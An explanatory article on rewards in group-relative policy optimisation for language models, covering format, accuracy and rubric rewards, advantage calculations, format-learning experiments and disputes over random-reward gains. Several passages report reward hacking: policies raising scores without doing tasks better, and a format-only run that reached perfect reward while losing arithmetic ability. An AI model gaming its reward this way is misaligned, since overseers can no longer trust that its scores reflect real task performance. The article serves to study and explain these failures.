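# Format, accuracy and rubric rewards in reinforcement learning for language models, on checkable and open-ended tasks

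## What does a reward do in group-relative policy optimisation?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches it to assign a probability to every possible next token. A pretrained model can already answer many questions correctly on some attempts but not others. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question, a program or a second model scores the answer, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy. Supervised fine-tuning, the main alternative, trains the model to reproduce a written answer to each question, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own answers. What the model learns therefore depends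 heavily on how those answers are scored.

A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training, including any reasoning before the final answer. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several rollouts for the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls GRPO the workhorse of current training on reasoning tasks with checkable answers.

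### Tasks and rewards

A task is checkable if a program can decide whether a response succeeds, for instance by running tests on code or by comparing the response with a stored answer, called the reference answer. In a multiple-choice task, the policy picks one of several listed options, and the program only has to compare option labels. In a short-answer task, the policy writes the answer itself, usually a number, an expression, a name or a short phrase. The same answer can take several forms, and the program must first use a component called the extractor to find it in the response. An open-ended task, such as writing a letter or giving advice, has many good responses, so a program can't determine whether a response is good by comparing it with a single reference.

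Mathematical proofs don't fit this division well. A proof is either valid or not, but the Chinese company DeepSeek left proofs out of the training data for its R1 model because their correctness was hard to determine (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

Three kinds of reward correspond roughly to these tasks:

- A format reward pays for the form of a response, whatever its content. If the instructions ask for the final answer in a box, a response to "What is 17 × 24?" earns the format reward for a box containing 400.
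- An accuracy reward pays for a final answer that matches the reference, here 408.
- A rubric reward comes from a judge, a second language model that grades the response against a list of weighted criteria, usually written for that one question. For a request to explain why antibiotics do not cure a cold, one criterion might be that the response identifies colds as viral. The software combines the judge's verdicts into a single number.

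Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using rewards that a program can check. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) includes matching a known answer, executing code, and checking constraints such as output format. Mroueh notes that when no reference answer exists, developers can ask a judge whether the response is correct. An older option is the reward model, which learns from human preferences to give a whole response one score, without separate criteria.

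### One training step

The software draws a question $q$ from the training set and has the policy answer it $G$ times. Sampling is random, so the rollouts $o_1,\dots,o_G$ differ. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, used a group size $G$ of 64, and DeepSeek used 16 for its R1 models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) used 5 to train a model of 0.8 billion parameters.

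Each rollout then receives a reward $r_i$, which the software converts into an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

Subtracting the mean $\mu$ measures each reward relative to the policy's average on that question. Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ puts groups with small and large spreads of reward on a common scale. Training then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

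GRPO differs from its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), mainly in using the group average as its baseline. PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that is typically about as large as the policy and learns to predict the reward to come. The value model takes extra memory and computation. According to *DeepSeekMath*, it is also hard to train well, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token while the value model must be accurate at every token.

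The update itself raises the following quantity by adjusting the parameters $\theta$:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and sampled groups. The current policy is $\pi_\theta$, the policy that produced the rollouts is $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference copy, normally the model before this training. The ratio $\rho_i$ measures how much more probable the rollout has become since the policy produced it. It starts at 1 and then changes because the software usually makes several updates from one round of sampling. For R1-Zero, the first of the R1 models, DeepSeek sampled 8,192 answers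 at a time and used them in 16 successive batches.

Clipping limits how far the policy can move on a single round of samples. Mroueh shows that when the advantage is positive, the first term stops growing once $\rho_i$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, and when it is negative, the term stops growing once $\rho_i$ falls below $1-\varepsilon$. Jayadas and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2, so the incentive to reinforce a good rollout disappears once it is 1.2 times as probable as before. DeepSeek used a much higher value, 10, in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1. Its researchers found that a low value cuts off the learning signal for many tokens and harms performance, while a high one can make training unstable.

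The last term penalises drift from the reference copy. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, which GRPO estimates from the sampled text as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}-1 .$$

This penalty is zero when the two policies give the rollout the same probability and positive otherwise, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight. It guards against a policy that earns its reward at the expense of performance on other tasks. When Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) lowered the penalty in the PPO experiments in *Tülu 3*, the policy drifted further from its starting point and its average score over a broad set of tests typically fell. Even so, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration,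 and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to an open-source training library, sets $\beta$ to zero for a later GRPO variant.

In its original form, GRPO applies the formula token by token, and when the reward covers only the outcome, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. Good and bad steps in the same rollout are therefore reinforced or discouraged together. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pretrained models can reach right answers through wrong or incomplete reasoning, which an accuracy reward then reinforces. They also prove that sound reasoning becomes more likely on average, provided it leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does and the group is large and contains both right and wrong answers. Even then, an individual rollout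 that reaches the right answer through unsound reasoning is still reinforced.

### An example with eight rollouts

Suppose the policy attempts a mathematics problem eight times and the accuracy reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If only one attempt is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1\times7}/8$, or about 0.33. The right answer's advantage is $(1-0.125)/0.33$, or about 2.65, and each wrong answer's advantage is about −0.38.

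| Right answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by $G$. Software that divides by $G-1$ gives slightly smaller values, such as 2.47 instead of 2.65.

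Only the relative differences between rewards in a group matter. Adding 5 to all eight rewards raises the mean by 5 and leaves every advantage unchanged. Multiplying them all by 10 also leaves the advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) scores right and wrong answers as +1 and −1 and gets the same advantages as Mroueh does with 1 and 0. For the same reason, a lone reward of 0.1 among seven zeros produces an advantage of 2.65, as does a lone reward of 1 (the two differ very slightly if the software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). A reward's influence therefore depends less on its absolute size than on its size relative to the other differences in the group, which becomes important when developers add several rewards together.

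The other consequence is that a rare success counts for more than a common one. With $k$ right answers out of $G$, the formula reduces to

$$A_{\text{right}}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}} .$$

One success in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65, while six successes get 0.58 each. One success in 64 would get 7.94. A single wrong answer among seven right ones gets −2.65. The large advantage for a rare success is useful when a policy has just found its first correct solution to a hard problem. However, a guess or a checker's mistake gets the same weight if it is the only success in the group. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) leaves out the division by the standard deviation because the advantage of a rare success would otherwise grow without limit as the success rate approaches zero.

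The weight of one rollout differs from the weight of its whole group. Bay and Yearick show that, with 0/1 rewards and before clipping or the KL penalty comes into play, a group's total update equals

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_{\text{right}}-\bar s_{\text{wrong}}),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar s_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar s_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average directions in parameter space that make the right and the wrong rollouts more probable. The multiplier is 0.33 with one success in eight and reaches its maximum, 0.5, with four. A lone success dominates its own group, then, but an evenly split group has the larger multiplier.

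Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division because dividing gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Bay and Yearick compared the two rules in a simulation of 6,000 problems. On the quarter of problems that were hardest at the start, the average success rate reached 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. This result may not carry over to language models, because each simulated problem had its own single parameter, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for every problem. Hugging Face's library also offers a compromise that takes the mean over the group and the standard deviation over the whole batch of questions.

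### Groups in which every rollout scores the same

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The reward then contributes nothing to the update, so the policy learns nothing about the task from that group. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that the update can still be nonzero, because the KL penalty, where developers keep it, pulls the policy towards the reference copy.

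Such groups are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that all $G$ rollouts succeed or all fail is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With eight rollouts, that is under 1% for a problem the policy solves half the time and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, using success rates from 64 attempts at each problem by Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal. Groups of 64 would reduce that to 17%, but no group size would help with the 11.2% that the model had solved either never or always. These figures describe a fixed model on one dataset. During training, the share changes as the policy improves, because it begins to answer some problems correctly every time.

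All-wrong groups are the more worrying kind because the policy still has something to learn from those problems. *Max Out GRPO Signal* calls the problems that the policy almost never solves the "dead zone". Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the paper's hard problems within 16 attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong problems and relative performance across checkpoints of two GRPO variants. This does not show that the missing signal caused the poor performance, because a weaker policy also fails more problems.

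*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same property more favourably, as a natural curriculum that concentrates training on problems at the edge of what the policy can do. Even so, the computation spent on groups in which every answer gets the same reward is wasted. The DAPO variant discards these groups and samples replacements, which requires generating more rollouts. Another option is to give wrong answers different rewards, for example through partial credit.

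### Where the method and the rewards came from

Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, with scores from a learned reward model. Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way raised its accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The share of problems the model solved at least once in several attempts did not improve. The researchers concluded that training had mostly increased how often the model gave correct answers it could already produce.

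The name RLVR dates from November 2024, when Lambert and colleagues published Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models. They used PPO but replaced the reward model with programs that checked answers to GSM8K and MATH problems and whether responses followed the constraints in their instructions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this last stage of training raised the GSM8K score from 84.3% to 87.6% and the MATH score from 42.0% to 43.7%. Adding a reward model's scores to the checks gave worse results on GSM8K and noisier results elsewhere.

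DeepSeek brought GRPO and rule-based rewards together in January 2025. It trained R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model of 671 billion parameters, with no supervised fine-tuning in between, and gave each rollout the sum of two rewards with equal weight:

$$r=r_{\text{accuracy}}+r_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy reward came from matching a final answer with the reference or running code against test cases. The format reward required the model to enclose its reasoning in a pair of tags. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because, in its experience, they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, in which the policy raises its score without doing the task better. It added that retraining them takes considerable computation and complicates the process.

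DeepSeek's reasoning data included about 26,000 mathematics questions with short answers and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, each with four to eight options. When training the full R1 model, DeepSeek added open-ended requests. It had no rule for scoring these, so it used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. It used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

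In this recipe, the format reward only kept the reasoning separate from the answer and made the reasoning easier to inspect. *Reasoning Curriculum*, a later project, rewards correctness alone, on the ground that format rewards can hinder exploration.

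## What does a model learn when only the format is rewarded?

A format reward usually comes from a simple pattern match for the required tags or box. Some versions also require an answer that the checking program can read. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, gave a reward of 1 whenever the program could extract a final answer, right or wrong. Neither version uses the reference answer, so a model can earn the full reward with faulty reasoning or a wrong answer.

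Policies learn such a pattern quickly because it is the same for every question. An update that makes the closing tag more probable on one problem makes it more probable on the others too, whereas learning that 17 × 24 is 408 helps little with the next problem. Instruction-tuned models also tend to produce the pattern in some responses already, so format rewards often differ within a group, and GRPO learns from those differences. If a policy uses the tags in 44% of its responses to every question, only about 1% of groups of eight will have eight identical format rewards. At 97%, more than three quarters of the groups will, and the format reward will contribute little to further training.

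Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked how Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, changed internally as it trained on mathematics with GRPO. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into interpretable features. The features that grew most corresponded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the delimiters around formulas. About 86% of the total growth came in the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly.

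### A model that learned the tags and lost the arithmetic

In a small experiment from June 2026, the experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems, with eight rollouts per problem and a limit of 512 tokens per response. The experimenter prompted the model to solve each problem step by step and put its final answer between two answer tags. One run rewarded only the tags, a second rewarded only accuracy, and a third rewarded both, with weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for format.

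The accuracy reward gave credit if the right number appeared anywhere in the response. The experimenter tracked accuracy separately by comparing the last number in each response with the reference answer.

| Reward | Measure | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | Format compliance | 0.438 | 0.968 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Format only | Last-number accuracy | 0.228 | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
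| Accuracy only | Format compliance | 0.390 | 0.155 | 0.113 | 0.062 |
| Accuracy only | Last-number accuracy | 0.258 | 0.335 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
| Combined | Format compliance | 0.390 | 0.645 | 0.743 | 0.838 |
| Combined | Last-number accuracy | 0.258 | 0.223 | 0.268 | 0.325 |

In the format-only run, the model reached a perfect reward but lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. The experimenter attributes this to the advantages shrinking to zero once nearly every response has the tags, which leaves nothing to protect accuracy. That could explain why accuracy never recovered, but most of the fall came in the first 20 steps, while the format reward was still producing strong updates.

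Those updates may have reinforced easy ways of producing the tags. The prompt illustrated the tags with the number 42, and a response that copied this example would have earned the full reward. The token limit also favoured short responses, because a long solution could reach the limit before the closing tag. Both explanations are untested.

In the accuracy-only run, the model largely stopped using the tags, since using them earned no reward. In the combined run, both format and accuracy improved, and accuracy rose almost as much as it did under the accuracy reward alone. The experimenter had expected the model to learn the format, which was easier, at the expense of accuracy.

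Each result comes from a single training run. The collapse in accuracy is too large to be measurement noise, but another random seed might behave differently. Model size also matters. Under the same lenient accuracy reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's format compliance rose from 0.230 to 0.398 instead of collapsing.

### Does the most accurate extractor make the best reward?

The same experimenter then checked how well three extractors identified correct answers. The lenient extractor accepted the right number anywhere in the response, the last-number extractor read only the final number, and the strict extractor read only the text between the tags. Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 read 500 responses and recorded the answer each one gave. Its labels matched the experimenter's in 48 of 50 test cases, and the experimenter traced both disagreements to human error.

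Precision is the share of credited responses that are correct, recall is the share of correct responses that receive credit, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The table also gives the results of using each extractor as the reward in a separate training run. The greedy column gives the judge's accuracy scores on 50 new problems, with the model always choosing its most probable next token. The sampled column gives last-number accuracy with random sampling, as in training.

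| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Greedy accuracy after training | Sampled accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.703 | 0.964 | 0.813 | 0.460 | 0.343 |
| Last number | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 0.320 | 0.325 |
| Strict tags | 0.957 | 0.314 | 0.473 | 0.480 | 0.282 |
| Untrained model | – | – | – | 0.460 | 0.265 |

The strict extractor missed 96 of the 140 correct responses, mostly because the tags were absent. The lenient extractor credited 57 wrong responses in which the right number appeared somewhere in the working. The last-number extractor made few mistakes of either kind, but it would misread the answer in a response ending "Mike pays $3 every 7 days" as 7.

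The last-number extractor was the most accurate, but training with it gave the worst score under greedy decoding. The experimenter read the responses and found small arithmetic errors rather than broken formatting. This may be because GRPO trains on sampled responses and can improve the average sample without improving the most probable response.

This is weak evidence against using an accurate extractor as a reward. The gap between 0.460 and 0.320 is seven problems out of 50, which chance could produce, and the gap between 0.460 and 0.480 is one problem. Under sampling, all three trained models beat the untrained one, and the model trained with the strict reward scored lowest of the three.

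### Gains that come from readable answers

In the strict run, too, most of the reward gain came from tags that made existing answers readable. Reward rose from 0.100 to 0.270 during training and format compliance rose from 0.417 to 0.890, but last-number accuracy rose only from 0.265 to 0.282. Judged by reward alone, this format learning could be mistaken for a near tripling of accuracy.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, express measured accuracy as a product:

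$$\text{measured accuracy}=q\times u$$

Here $q$ is the share of responses in which the extractor finds an answer, and $u$ is the share of those answers that are right. A model can raise its score by increasing $q$ alone.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K for 100 steps, asking it to put the final answer after four hash marks. Accuracy rose from 11.1% to 75.4% when measured with a strict extractor that read only the answer in this position. With a lenient extractor that fell back on the last number in the response, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 75.4%, so the gain was less than 5 points instead of 64. Two human annotators judged a sample of the responses, which gave an estimated gain of 2 to 5 points, with a margin of error that included no gain or a loss.

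The result depended on which format the model already knew. This Qwen model already gave boxed answers reliably, and when the researchers asked for and rewarded that format instead, the strict score rose by only 6.9 points. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that started out poor at both formats, gained about 30 points with either.

A format reward can also help a model reach an answer. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, with the format reward alone. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 65.0%. A judge that ignored the box gave the untrained model almost the same starting score, 35.8%, so the low score was not due to correct answers written outside the box. About 40% of the untrained model's responses ended in repetition, which could prevent it from giving a final answer, so learning to box an answer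 probably taught it to finish its responses.

To separate this effect from better reasoning, Wang and colleagues trained one model with a format reward and another with an accuracy reward, both on the same single problem. The models boxed their answers about equally often, in 96% and 97% of responses, but the format-reward model scored 65.4% and the accuracy-reward model scored 72.8%. This 7.4-point difference is a better estimate of what the accuracy reward added than the full 36.8-point rise.

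Du and colleagues also found some improvement beyond formatting. They continued training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, and accuracy measured without regard to format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. But a newly correct answer doesn't necessarily mean a new ability. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they took 29 GSM8K problems that the model solved only after training, and found that the untrained model solved each at least once in 64 attempts.

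Formatting can also make training on mathematics appear to improve performance in other subjects. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared four 7-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics with their untrained versions, using multiple-choice tests on general knowledge and science. The untrained models tended to write "The correct answer is B", while the trained ones more often put B in a box. With answer extractors copied from public code, the average gain from training was 22.5 points. With an extractor that also accepted answers stated in the text, the gain was only 4.0 points, so 82% of the original gain was due to formatting. When language models read the responses instead, the figure was 77%.

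This share varies with the extractor and the model. It was 56% for a public extractor that also looked for letters in the text. It was about 2% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, because the untrained version already boxed nearly every answer when asked.

### Were published baselines too low?

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that several prominent results had a similar problem. They compared the starting scores in seven reinforcement learning papers with scores for the same models in official releases and independent evaluations. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low. In some cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did in a standard evaluation. They suspected that the low starting scores came from unfamiliar answer formats, poor answer extraction, unsuitable sampling temperatures (settings that control randomness),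 short output limits and prompts without worked examples. They argued that a gain is not evidence of better reasoning if better evaluation settings can produce the same gain without training.

The clearest example is Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. *Spurious Rewards*, which tested random and incorrect rewards, reported a starting score of about 49%. An independent evaluation found 64.3%, and two other projects found 63.6% and 64.8%. If the starting score was 64.3%, the paper's original gain from correct rewards would fall from 28.8 points to about 14, the gain from random rewards from 21.4 points to about 6, and the gain from a format reward would almost disappear.

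Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a second-hand summary of the critique, lists the suspected faults in the other six papers:

- *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500. The suspected faults were a poor temperature setting, such as 0.1, and different procedures for the two models. The revised paper gives temperatures of 0 or 0.6, depending on the benchmark.
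- *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* started from a model that couldn't follow the GSM8K answer format. With boxed answers, the untrained model beat the trained one.
- *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* tested its starting model without worked examples and in an unsuitable format. With examples, the untrained model did at least as well as the trained one.
- *Reinforcing General Reasoners without Verifiers* used a temperature of 0, which the documentation for Qwen3 advises against.
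- *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* used a very low temperature.
- *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* gave starting scores well below those found elsewhere, possibly because the evaluation settings differed before and after training.

These are suspicions, because Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and didn't rerun the models. One reader objected that a better evaluation might add 15 points to the trained model as well, leaving the gain intact. Chandak and colleagues agreed that it would be better to test both models in the same way, but said that, to their knowledge, the papers' trained models were not public. They also accepted the milder conclusion that the papers gave too little evidence for confidence in their claims, and acknowledged that it is not entirely fair to compare a trained model without worked examples to an untrained one with them.

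*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later publication by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that the team's findings held across several prompts. It also reports that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over its default prompt. This partly supports the critics, since changing the prompt helped nearly as much as training with random rewards. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* still reports a gain of 21.4 points from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones.

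In the October 2025 revision of their paper, Wang and colleagues address the problem more directly by using the format-only run as a baseline. They count 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained on MATH500 as improvement beyond formatting, and 7.0 of the 18.1 points gained across six mathematics benchmarks.

Their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are more mixed. Training on one problem raised its MATH500 score from 51.0% to 79.2%, which is still about 15 points above the starting score of 64.3% measured independently. However, the untrained model scored 75.4% when its prompt included the same problem and a model-written solution.

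### When is a format reward useful?

The format reward alone added 29 points to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH500 score but reduced Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's GSM8K accuracy to nearly zero. What each model lacked at the start may partly explain the difference. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often failed to finish, so learning to give a boxed answer helped. For the 0.5B model, a search for the last number could already find the answer in most correct solutions, so learning the format had little to add. The experiments also used different training problems and response limits, and Wang and colleagues took their scores from the checkpoint with the best average, which would hide any later decline.

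A format reward is therefore most useful alongside an accuracy reward, when a model can do the task but doesn't give its answer in a readable form. The format reward's influence then fades without any change to the reward weights, because once every rollout in a group has the tags, the shared bonus cancels out and only differences in accuracy remain. Without an accuracy reward, nothing in training favors correct answers, so the policy can lose the reasoning that produced them.

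Sometimes a better prompt makes the format reward unnecessary. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score from 11.1% to 55.5% under Chang and colleagues' strict extractor. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) also found that Qwen2.5 base models reason well even without a prompt template.

Training on one format can also make a model worse at following another. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct put its answer after four hash marks in 95% of responses when asked to. Chang and colleagues trained it with an accuracy reward that required boxed answers, then asked for hash marks again. In four of five training runs, the share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and nearly all the responses that didn't follow the request used a box instead. In the fifth run, the share rose by 2.5 points.

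A model may follow the requested format but put a different answer in the required place from the one it worked out. Chang and colleagues used MATH500 to test a model trained to give its answer after hash marks. In 67 of 500 responses, it put the correct answer in a box but wrote a wrong one after the hash marks.

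## Why can random or wrong rewards raise a model's score?

A format reward at least encourages something useful, an answer that a program can find. *Spurious Rewards* tested rewards with even less connection to the task, including a coin flip, and some models still improved on mathematics problems. If a coin flip can add 20 points to a model's score, a 20-point gain from a new reward is not evidence that the model learned anything from it.

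### Six ways to earn a reward

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 rollouts per problem and leaving out the KL penalty. Between runs they changed the rule for earning a reward of 1, and two of the rules also reduced the number of training problems. The table gives the MATH500 gains reported in the first version of the paper (June 2025), from a starting score of 49.4%.

| Reward | What earned a reward of 1 | Gain (points) |
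|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the reference answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| One problem | Matching the reference answer, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Wrong label | Matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Including a non-empty box | 13.8 |

The latest version of *Spurious Rewards*, from February 2026, keeps the figures for correct and random rewards, but the smaller differences in the table are less dependable. Before the paper's release, co-author Nathan Lambert reported gains of 24.6 points for correct answers, 19.8 for format and 15.8 for random rewards in the Interconnects post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. Format rewards produced a larger gain than random rewards in the post but a smaller one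 in the paper. As Chandak and colleagues pointed out, this model's starting score is also low, which probably inflates every gain.

The majority-vote and wrong-label rewards both used the untrained model's most common answer as the label, but for the wrong-label reward the researchers kept only the problems on which that answer was wrong. The wrong-label reward therefore favoured mistakes that the model already tended to make. The researchers suggest two reasons why this could help. Many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the working behind them may be mostly sound. A response must also contain a readable answer to match any label, so the reward partly acts as a format reward.

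On the 2024 AIME, random and wrong-label rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewards based on correct answers. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than all the models in the study, rewards not based on correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

The team repeated the experiment on eight other models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The general-purpose models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B improved clearly under every non-random reward. The two OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored about the same as before under the random, wrong-label and format rewards, and improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Under the uninformative rewards, the scores of Meta's Llama models mostly stayed about the same or fell.

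### Clipping and existing habits

The *Spurious Rewards* team's explanation is that GRPO's clipping rule amplifies whatever the model already tends to write. The argument starts from a puzzle. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gets many problems right, so a coin flip will often reward right answers, but it will penalise right answers just as often. The average advantage is zero for right and wrong answers alike. Clipping can nevertheless give the updates a direction:

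1. Over the eight updates that follow each round of sampling in this study, the ratio $\rho$ of a token's new probability to its old one moves away from 1.
2. While $\rho$ stays between 0.8 and 1.2, rewards and penalties push the token up and down equally on average, and the pushes cancel.
3. Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward pushes but keeps the downward ones. Below 0.8, it removes the downward pushes but keeps the upward ones. In both cases, the average push is back towards the old probability.
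4. These limits are proportional to the old probability. A token that started at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes it back down. A token that started at 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024.
5. Likely tokens can therefore drift upwards freely, while unlikely ones soon meet resistance. Over many updates, the policy concentrates on the responses it already favoured.

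In symbols, the average update for a token under random rewards is

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta J]=\mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[s(\rho)\,\nabla_\theta\rho\big],\qquad s(\rho)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } \rho<1-\varepsilon\\ \phantom{+}0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le 1+\varepsilon\\ -1 & \text{if } \rho>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is the probability of a positive advantage multiplied by the average size of a positive advantage.

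Amplifying a habit raises a model's score only if the model is right more often when it uses that habit. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH500 responses, although it could not run the code and made up the output. It was right in 60.9% of the responses with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. OLMo2-7B never wrote code, so it had no coding habit to amplify. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned version, wrote code in 98.0% of responses but was right less often with it (21.0%) than without it (40.0%).

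The researchers also changed the habit directly by making models begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python". Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. In another test, they gave no reward to responses containing the word "python". Format rewards then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but wrong-label rewards helped as much as before on MATH500, so code can't be the only useful habit. Avoiding repetition seems to be another, since rewarding responses without heavily repeated text also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models.

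The evidence that clipping is responsible is weaker. With clipping, random rewards consistently raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. When the researchers removed the clipping rule, the score did not improve meaningfully on average, but runs varied widely and some reached high scores. They also prevented clipping by making only one update per round of sampling, which keeps $\rho$ at 1. Those runs showed no clear gain either, but they had only an eighth as many updates.

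In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute that clipping explains the higher scores. They trained the same model on the same problems with random rewards and found that clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

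That calculation is weaker evidence than it seems, because under random rewards the unclipped part averages to zero, while a small correction in a consistent direction could add up over hundreds of updates. The runs without clipping are better evidence. Both teams saw some of them succeed, so clipping is not necessary for a gain, although it may make gains more frequent or training more stable.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether random rewards help by making the policy more confident. The variety of the model's responses fell during training with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case, so greater confidence alone doesn't explain the gains.

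### Test problems the model has already seen

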